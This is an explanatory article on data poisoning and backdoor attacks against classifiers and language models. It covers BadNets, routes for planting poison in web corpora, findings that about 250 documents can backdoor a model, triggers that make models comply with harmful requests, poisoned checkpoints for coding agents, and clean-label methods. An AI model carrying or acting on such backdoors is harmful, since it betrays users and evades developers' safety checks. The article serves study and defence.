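# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on language models, and why defences miss them

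## What data poisoning and backdoors are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a learned behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, a backdoored model behaves much like a model without a backdoor, so it tends to pass the usual checks.

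Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed to data poisoning because they are trained on so much text. Developers collect most of it from the public web, where anyone can publish, and get some of the rest from contractors and outside datasets.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting those weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

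In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training program runs through a large text corpus and compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The loss measures the error:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $w_t$ for the token at position $t$. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. From the loss the program computes the gradient $\nabla L$, which gives the direction and size of the change that the example calls for in each weight. (Strictly, the gradient points towards higher loss, so the program steps the opposite way.) One step of training is then

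$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

with $\eta$ a small number that sets the length of the step. The program averages the gradients of a batch of examples, takes a step, and goes on to the next batch. Poisoning works through that average. Nothing in the formula refers to who wrote a text or why, so a planted page moves the weights by the same rule as an honest one.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Several further stages, together known as post-training, take care of that. Supervised fine-tuning comes first. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model was trained on, defines it as training on pairs of a prompt and a response with the same next-token loss. Then comes preference training, where each example is a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. In the older method, reinforcement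 learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model $r$ to score answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write its loss as

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the loss is small when the better answer scores well above the worse one. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the weights towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one directly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward with a fixed rule, for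 instance a check that a sum comes out right.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose training data is all public. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more selective text and 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, before supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning set released for the previous generation, OLMo 2, has about 939,000 prompts. A poisoned example is a web page in pretraining and a prompt with a bad response in supervised fine-tuning. In preference data, it can be as little as a pair with the two answers swapped.

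### A backdoor in a review classifier

Suppose a shop trains a model to sort product reviews into positive and negative. The training set has 10,000 reviews, 50 of which come from an attacker. Each of those 50 is plainly negative, mentions a nonexistent kettle called the Brindlewick, and is labelled "positive".

The model gets most reviews right by relying on words like "broken" and "delightful". In the attacker's 50 reviews, those words lead it to predict a label that doesn't match the attacker's, so the loss stays high and training keeps adjusting the model to reduce it. The easiest adjustment is to treat the name "Brindlewick" as overwhelming evidence of a positive review. This lowers the loss on the 50 without raising it on the other 9,950, because none of those contain the name. The trained model has a backdoor with "Brindlewick" as its trigger and the label "positive" as its payload.

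The shop tests the model on 1,000 reviews it had set aside, and the model gets 94% right, the same as it would have without the poison. If the backdoor doesn't affect other inputs, it can lower test accuracy by at most the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, which is zero for a made-up name. A larger test set from the same source would not help. The shop would have to test the word itself, and it has no reason to think of it. The same problem applies to full-scale language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that typical evaluations can miss a behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions.

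In *BadNets*, the paper that brought backdoors to neural networks, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts the result only if it does well on a private test set. To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, they added to its training set copies of images with a small bright mark in one corner and a false label. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean images, and in some cases it was slightly below. On marked images, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time.

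They then backdoored networks that classify traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. These averages slightly understate the damage. In the worst of the three networks, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked only overall accuracy would probably have accepted all three networks, though one who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck on it, and one of the networks classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

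Data poisoning is older than BadNets. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, an attack on spam filters used training emails marked as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail too. Such attacks make the whole classifier worse, and anyone who tracks its accuracy will notice. Gu and colleagues point out the same weakness in an attack on jointly trained networks that slightly preceded theirs: with 10% of the data poisoned, the network got one class wrong 99% of the time, which a test set would have shown at once. BadNets made the network misbehave only when the input contained a trigger. Backdoor attacks on text models followed within a few years. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) cover 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of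 Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, and find that the earliest attacks inserted a fixed word or a few odd characters, which stand out to anyone reading the sentence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list whole sentences and writing styles among the later triggers in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*.

### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacker with the least access can only put documents where a developer might collect them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes this case as particularly worrying because an outsider needs no contact with the developer. But this attacker does not control whether the documents pass the developer's filters or what training follows.

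An attacker who can alter a fine-tuning set intervenes later in training than one who poisons pretraining data. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes a third party who contributes examples to such a set but has no access to the model. A dishonest employee at a contractor would fit this description. *Agentic Backdoors* objects that ordinary web users cannot alter fine-tuning data. That is fair, although such data also often comes from outside the company.

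The attacker with the most access controls training itself and hands over a finished model, as in BadNets. This attacker can change the loss function or set weights by hand, without poisoning any data. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, where the victim runs its own training on bad data, but the literature uses "poisoning" for both. Results that depend on a custom loss function are weak evidence of what an attacker can do by posting an anonymous web page.

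Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows, independently of what the attacker controls. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send the model queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between, and the attacker often prepares the poison on a surrogate model, which is trained or borrowed to stand in for the victim's. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it will face. NIST counts that as white-box knowledge and justifies studying such strong attackers as a test of the worst case. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which a stranger posting on the web usually would not.

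Prompt injection differs from data poisoning and backdoors because it changes the model's input and not the model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process while in use, either by typing them in or by hiding them in a web page, email or document that the application later fetches. This works because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. The effect ends when the text is removed, whereas a backdoor is stored in the weights and is copied with them. People also use "poisoning" for attacks that leave the weights unchanged, such as tampering with a retrieval store (the documents that an application looks things up in) or an assistant's saved memory. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that the word is insufficient on its own because the thing being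 poisoned varies. The same web page can be used for both prompt injection and data poisoning if a chatbot fetches it and a developer later trains on it.

A backdoor also needs a trigger in the input, so NIST describes backdoor attacks as requiring control over both training and test data. This is true when the trigger is a sticker in an image. With text, the attacker can sometimes rely on other people to supply the trigger. For example, if the trigger is the name of a real product, every customer who writes about that product sets off the payload.

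### What counts as a label

The Brindlewick attack is dirty-label because its reviews are negative but labelled "positive". Anyone who read one of the 50 reviews would see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct for the input, so the attacker would have to use, for example, favourable reviews of the Brindlewick labelled "positive".

"Clean" has two definitions. Fendley and colleagues count a poisoned example as clean if a human reader would give it the same label. NIST counts an attack as clean if the attacker doesn't control the labels, as in malware detection, where attackers can submit files but antivirus tools label them. The two definitions usually agree, except when an attacker who could falsify the labels leaves them correct to pass inspection. The first is more useful for judging how well an attack hides, because it is the human reader who has to spot the poison.

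When the output is free text, there is no short list of labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the response takes the label's place, and "clean" means that a competent reader would accept it as an answer to the prompt. In preference data, the label is the ranking of the two answers. In pretraining, each token is the label for the text before it, and the most one can check is whether the document looks unobjectionable. Fendley and colleagues propose counting how often human readers agree with the labels of the poisoned examples, instead of calling an attack clean or dirty. Collecting those judgements is laborious, so researchers generally use only edits that should preserve the meaning, such as synonym swaps. Small edits are riskier in text than in images, where a few altered pixels change nothing for the viewer, because inserting the single word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

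### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. If the shop added the kettle's name to 200 negative reviews and the model called 190 of them positive, the rate would be 95%. But the model might mistakenly call 12 of the same reviews positive without the name, in which case the backdoor would account for only 89 of the 95 percentage points. Sanderson and colleagues therefore report the rate with and without the trigger.

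For free text someone has to decide what counts as success. Fendley and colleagues write the general formula as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(y_i,\, M(T(x_i))\big)$$

where $T$ adds the trigger to input $x_i$, $M$ is the poisoned model, $y_i$ is the reference answer and $F$ returns a score between 0 and 1. In a classifier, $F$ just checks for the attacker's chosen label. Elsewhere $F$ may be a second model that rates how insulting a text is, or a person reading the answers, as in the work of Sanderson and colleagues. Two success rates with different versions of $F$ behind them are not really comparable.

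The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, but papers calculate it differently. Some count examples and others count tokens, and a few long documents can be a tiny share of the examples but a noticeable share of the tokens. Sometimes the rate is a share of only part of the data. Sanderson and colleagues state their fine-tuning rate as a fraction of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, within a set of 24,500. Two per cent of those 4,500 is 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the full set.

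A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. If the shop runs a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate over its 10,000 reviews, it catches 45 of the 50 poisoned reviews and also flags about 100 clean ones. A person could sort through those in an afternoon. In a pretraining corpus where one document in a million is poisoned, the same detector would flag about 11,000 clean documents for every poisoned one it caught.

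## How poisoned text reaches a training set, and how much is needed

Most papers on data poisoning assume the poison is already in the training set and study its effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how it would get there. They knew of no real attack on a dataset collected from the web, and thought one possible reason was that nobody had worked out how an outside attacker could ensure that a developer collected a particular page.

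### Routes into a web corpus

Carlini and colleagues found two ways to get poisoned content into a training set. The first works on datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of captions and addresses for about 400 million images, which each user must download from the original sites. If a domain on the list has lapsed, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it see different content. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought the domains behind 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older lists are the most exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day a similar dataset, COYO-700M, was released, control of 0.1% of its images would have cost less than $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly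 a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, made a model trained on that copy misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

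Attackers' second route is Wikipedia, which developers train on through periodic snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps any that is present when it is taken, and the timing was predictable. Carlini and colleagues used the public edit history to estimate that an attacker could have got malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves and did not account for the bans and rate limits that an attacker would face at this scale, so the true figures are surely lower.

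Both problems have partial remedies. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, so a dataset that comes with hashes lets users discard any image that someone has replaced. Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers got in touch. Checking them also discards many harmless images, because website owners resize and recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day, by which time editors would have reverted about 90% of the bad edits that they eventually revert. Neither remedy helps much with Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most pretraining text, because it has no editors and no trusted original to compare a page with.

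Common Crawl is also where most of the exposure lies. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, while Common Crawl makes up 97%. They looked at text that strangers can add to pages they don't own, chiefly in comment sections. Such text enters a corpus only if it gets past three obstacles, so they multiplied three probabilities:

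$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{open}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured})$$

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they took stored copies of such pages, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the program that reduces a web page to plain text. The replacement came through in 71.9% of cases. The third probability depends on the filters that developers use to clean a corpus, and here they used the published ones for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained after that, which leaves 5.5%. The product is

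$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages, nearly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents.

The filters remove most of the planted text, but apparently not because of its content. They score whole pages, and a comment is a small part of a page. Pages with planted comments passed at a rate of 5.5%, close to the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. When Graf and colleagues had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had got through, survival did not improve significantly.

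The first of the three numbers is probably the weakest, because a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from just anybody. In the researchers' breakdown of 372,883 pages with comments, only about 23% had a form that worked without an account, and some of those sites will have protections against automated posting that don't show in the page's code. The researchers did not test anything on live websites. For the Dolma 3 filters, 0.13% therefore looks more like an upper limit than a middle estimate. Other developers' filters could be stricter or laxer.

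Advertisements fail to get poisoned text into a training set, even though anyone can buy them to place text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a page's scripts run, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the slots filled, but three quarters of them held a sealed frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. The few that contained readable text held automatic topic suggestions or stray code, not text written by an advertiser.

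### How many documents it takes

Whether 0.13% is worrying depends on how much poison an attack needs. Researchers used to assume that this was a fixed percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%, which made large models look safer than small ones because their corpora are larger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption with the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time.

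The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially, weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger.

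The measure of success was perplexity, which is high for garbled text. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the output was already visibly garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Models of each size also learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they had seen in between.

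A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000. That fixed amount is a shrinking share of a growing corpus:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
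| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of the tokens would have to write about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model. The experiment suggests that 250 would be enough. In Olmo 3's pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, 250 such documents would account for about 7 tokens in every hundred million. Applying the result to that corpus is an extrapolation, though, because it is more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment.

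The team suggests that clean text doesn't cancel out the poison because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another reason, as with the kettle reviews, is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they can weaken a backdoor only indirectly. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor's success rate did slowly fall.

Gibberish is a crude payload, so the team also tried one that leaves the model coherent, a switch from English to German. They started from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more of them when many were in the same batch, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on the poison. On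 seven standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the original.

The pattern was much the same in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them all without it. A phrase resembling the trigger occasionally worked too. The team got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's own fine-tuning service. The switch to German passed an 80% success rate there with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples (of which 90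 is 9%) or 100,000 (0.09%).

The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only for a given training procedure. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate ($\eta$ in the update rule), which an outside attacker doesn't control.

The team names two larger limits. Their payloads were simple, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples, or a number that grows with the corpus. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and in a small simulation of safety training it mostly did not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has since reported a more complex backdoor that survived clean post-training, but it measured the poison as a share of the corpus, so it doesn't settle whether the number of examples needed stays fixed as the corpus grows. Some attacks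 clearly do depend on the share, including one that passes on a hidden preference through harmless-looking text.

Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 documents with their own estimated inclusion rate of 0.13%. Getting poison into 250 documents of the final corpus would then mean trying roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comments. To allow for error, they give a range of 100,000 to a million pages. Automated posting could cover that many, but the calculation makes assumptions that favour the attacker. The documents in the pretraining experiment were long, contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish each, and went into the training data without passing any filter. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, and nobody has shown that 250 of them would plant a backdoor.

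Short comments can shift a model's preference. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. There was no trigger, so this was poisoning without a backdoor. They then took pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they favoured, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's chosen company 52.5% of the time, close to chance. With 0.001% of its training tokens poisoned, the figure was 63.7%, and with 0.1% it was 71.5%.

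These results also help show whether the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data, although the researchers report them by share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the poison rate. At a rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 percentage points relative to a clean model. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The shifts are nearly the same even though the poison rates differ by a factor of ten. The results match just as closely at higher doses, where 2.6 million poisoned tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 18.6 points and 2.8 million moved the 709-million-parameter model by 17.6. For this payload too, the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share, at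 least until the effect levels off.

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the shift, and more of it in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 54.0% of the time, against 51.3% for a clean one. With only three pairs of companies and 20 test items for each, that gap could easily be noise. The test also compares the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, which is quite different from testing the advice it would give a customer.

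### Poisoned datasets and published models

An attacker can bypass the web crawl by publishing a poisoned dataset or model for developers to download. Many companies fine-tune on datasets that others have shared, or start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model's weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a report by Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code on the machine where they work. (An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files and running commands.) ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes laboratory work in which researchers found it easy to plant backdoors in agents by the same two routes.

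A poisoned fine-tuning dataset does not have to survive the collection and filtering of web pages, and between 50 and 100 bad examples were enough in several of the fine-tuning experiments above. However, the attacker has to persuade someone to use the dataset. "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" notes that researchers have studied the practical side of attacking fine-tuning data much less than that of poisoning the web.

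A published model can carry ordinary malware or a backdoor in its learned behaviour, and the two are easy to confuse. Some file formats for storing models can also hold program code, which runs as soon as a user loads the file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites a report by the security company JFrog, which found files containing malware on public model-sharing sites in 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as "a conditional instruction". Scanners and safer file formats deal with malware but not with backdoors, because a backdoored model's file contains only numbers, just like a clean model's.

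A checkpoint can be backdoored without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a backdoored one by directly changing fewer than ten of its neurons. The technique needs no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Checking the training data would not reveal such a backdoor, but advanced AI agents were able to spot the edits.

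### What has happened outside the laboratory

Apart from the malware, everything above is either an experiment or an estimate. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had both changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in the other dataset, but that domain belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. The results are weak evidence about text datasets, and a careful attacker might have left no such trace, but few searches of this kind have been done.

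Some apparent cases of training-data poisoning involve live web search instead. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a web page of invented claims about reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claims. Developers don't train and release a new model within a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search.

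Protesters run most of the deliberate campaigns to spoil training data. The best-known tool, Nightshade, alters pictures to mislead image generators, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. Other tools produce text. Crawler tarpits such as Nepenthes, released in January 2025, trap AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, supplies crawlers with text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. Futurism, relying on a source who spoke to the technology news site The Register, reported that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, an extract from The Register's story, the project was inspired by the October 2025 finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The researchers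 had acknowledged in their paper that publishing this finding might encourage attacks, but judged that warning defenders mattered more.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that only 151 of 3,312 Reddit posts describing some action against AI involved data poisoning in this sense. Even so, Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents of the tools' output, from three sites that campaigners had disclosed on Reddit, and one page from a Nepenthes tarpit had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset.

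The researchers also ran samples of the tools' output through public filtering pipelines. Human reviewers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain. A standard code filter passed 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filter checks a program's form, not whether it works. It caught most of the tarpit text, but a trivial formatting change let most of that through.

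Nobody knows whether any released model is worse as a result. The 564 documents can't be compared directly with the 250 in the pretraining experiment, which all taught the same response to the same trigger, so their effects on the weights added up. The campaigners' pages contain thousands of unrelated mistakes, and Carlini and colleagues note that large models are robust to random errors in their training data. Most of the 564 are also in a raw archive that developers filter heavily before training. Poison Fountain would probably need sheer volume to make models worse, because its errors have no common target.

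## Clean-label poisoning with correctly labelled examples

Poisoned examples in a training set can still fail if someone reads and removes them. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for people to check at least a sample, and a wrong label is the easiest fault to spot. Clean-label attacks avoid that fault by using correctly labelled examples, but they give up the wrong labels that made the kettle attack so easy.

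### Why a wrong label gives poison away

A wrong label makes a backdoor easy to learn and easy to find for the same reason: the model's prediction for that example is badly off. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, explain the learning half with a very simple classifier. It adds up a weight for each word in a text and converts the total into a probability $p$ that the text is positive. If the label is "positive", the gradient for the trigger's weight $w_T$ comes to

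$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,(1 - p)$$

where $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger appears. Training steps against the gradient, so it raises the weight in proportion to $1 - p$, the size of the model's error. For a scathing review labelled "positive", $p$ might be 0.02, and each mention of the Brindlewick raises the weight by 0.98 units. For a glowing review with the same label, $p$ might be 0.98 and the increase only 0.02 units, 49 times smaller.

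Wrong labels also make poisoned examples easier to detect. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained an image classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank 50,000 others by loss, 100 of which carried a trigger and a false label. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Anyone who looked at those 20 would have seen that their labels were wrong.

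When every label is correct, a reviewer can't find the poisoned examples by checking labels. The input may still look odd because of the trigger or clumsy editing. There may also be a pattern across examples, such as 50 reviews of the unknown Brindlewick kettle, but a reviewer who read a random 300 of the shop's 10,000 reviews would see only one or two of them.

### Feature collision

The best-known early clean-label method needs no trigger because it aims at one particular input, the target. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, but can send other messages that end up in the filter's training data.

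Their experiments used images. The attacker picks a target $t$ and a base image $b$, which belongs to the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. The attacker then looks for a poisoned image $p$ that solves

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ gives the network's representation of an image just before its last layer. The first term is small when the network represents the new image almost as it represents the target. The second is small when the new image's pixels are close to those of the base, so that a person would give it the base's label. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. Both terms can be small at once because a network can have nearly the same representation for two images that look quite different to a person.

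The last layer of such a network separates classes of representations with a flat boundary. Before the attack, the poisoned image lies next to the target, on the target's side of the boundary. The poisoned image is labelled as the base class, so training rotates the boundary until the image is on the base class's side. The target is not in the training set, so training does not keep it on the correct side, and it usually ends up on the base class's side too.

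Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image. It succeeded every time, and average accuracy on the test pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up partly explains the perfect success rate. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so training could always fit the poisoned image exactly.

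A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained every layer of a smaller network. Training corrected the flaw in the earlier layers that had made the collision possible, so the poisoned image's representation moved back among its own class and the target's stayed where it was. To prevent this, they used about 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each with a faint overlay of the target. The network could not separate all of them from the target, so the target's representation moved with theirs. This caused a bird to be classified as a dog in about 60% of attempts. The overlay makes the attack less stealthy, because it is noticeable if too strong.

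The attacker also needs to know the network's representations, because a collision in one network may not be a collision in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, a 2019 follow-up, treats this as a problem for the method. The next section covers methods that use gradients instead.

### Label-consistent backdoors

A backdoor has to work on any input that contains the trigger, so colliding with one target is not enough. Tsipras and colleagues first tried the obvious clean-label version of BadNets, adding the trigger only to images already in the attacker's chosen class. The attack mostly failed, with a success rate above 50% for only one class in ten even when a quarter of the class's images were poisoned. The network could already recognise the images from their contents, so $1 - p$ was small and training did little to teach it the trigger.

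The researchers therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend each image part of the way towards another class. The other made small changes to the pixels, chosen to raise the loss of a separately trained network as much as possible. The second worked better. With 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, its success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same unless the attacker poisoned every image in a class. The network then relied on the trigger so completely that it no longer recognised the class without it.

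To check their explanation, they tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger present, the loss was as low as on clean images, and often lower. Without the trigger, it stayed high, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify these images. Adding a little random noise to the images made the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it weaker, probably because it destroyed the images' contents. A network trained on these heavily noised images learns to use the trigger when there is nothing else to go on, but not when the rest of the image points to another class.

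The researchers have weaker evidence that the poisoned images look harmless. They checked the labels themselves, without outside reviewers, and the original trigger was a clearly visible pattern in the corner of the image. When they made the trigger fainter, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough for the attack to work, but 300 were.

### Clean-label attacks on text

In text, readers can see every change. The usual way of solving the feature-collision formula also doesn't work, because it moves the input in tiny steps along a gradient and there are no intermediate values between two words.

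Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, adapted feature collision to these conditions. They took training sentences that already had the label they wanted the model to give the target, and swapped words for synonyms until each sentence's representation was close to the target's. They replaced the gradient steps with a search that repeatedly recombines the best candidates. Limits on perplexity and on change of meaning kept the sentences readable and their labels correct. A correctly labelled sentence could still be false. One news item changed "developing" nations to "developed" ones but still belonged under the same topic.

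The attack made a film-review classifier mislabel the chosen sentence in 98.0% of 300 attempts, and about 40 poisoned sentences were enough. The success rate was 99.0% on offensive posts and 92.8% on news topics. As in the dog and fish experiment, the language model stayed frozen and only a small layer on top of it was trained on the poisoned data, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Accuracy on clean film reviews also fell from 92.3% to 89.7%, a drop that a careful developer would investigate.

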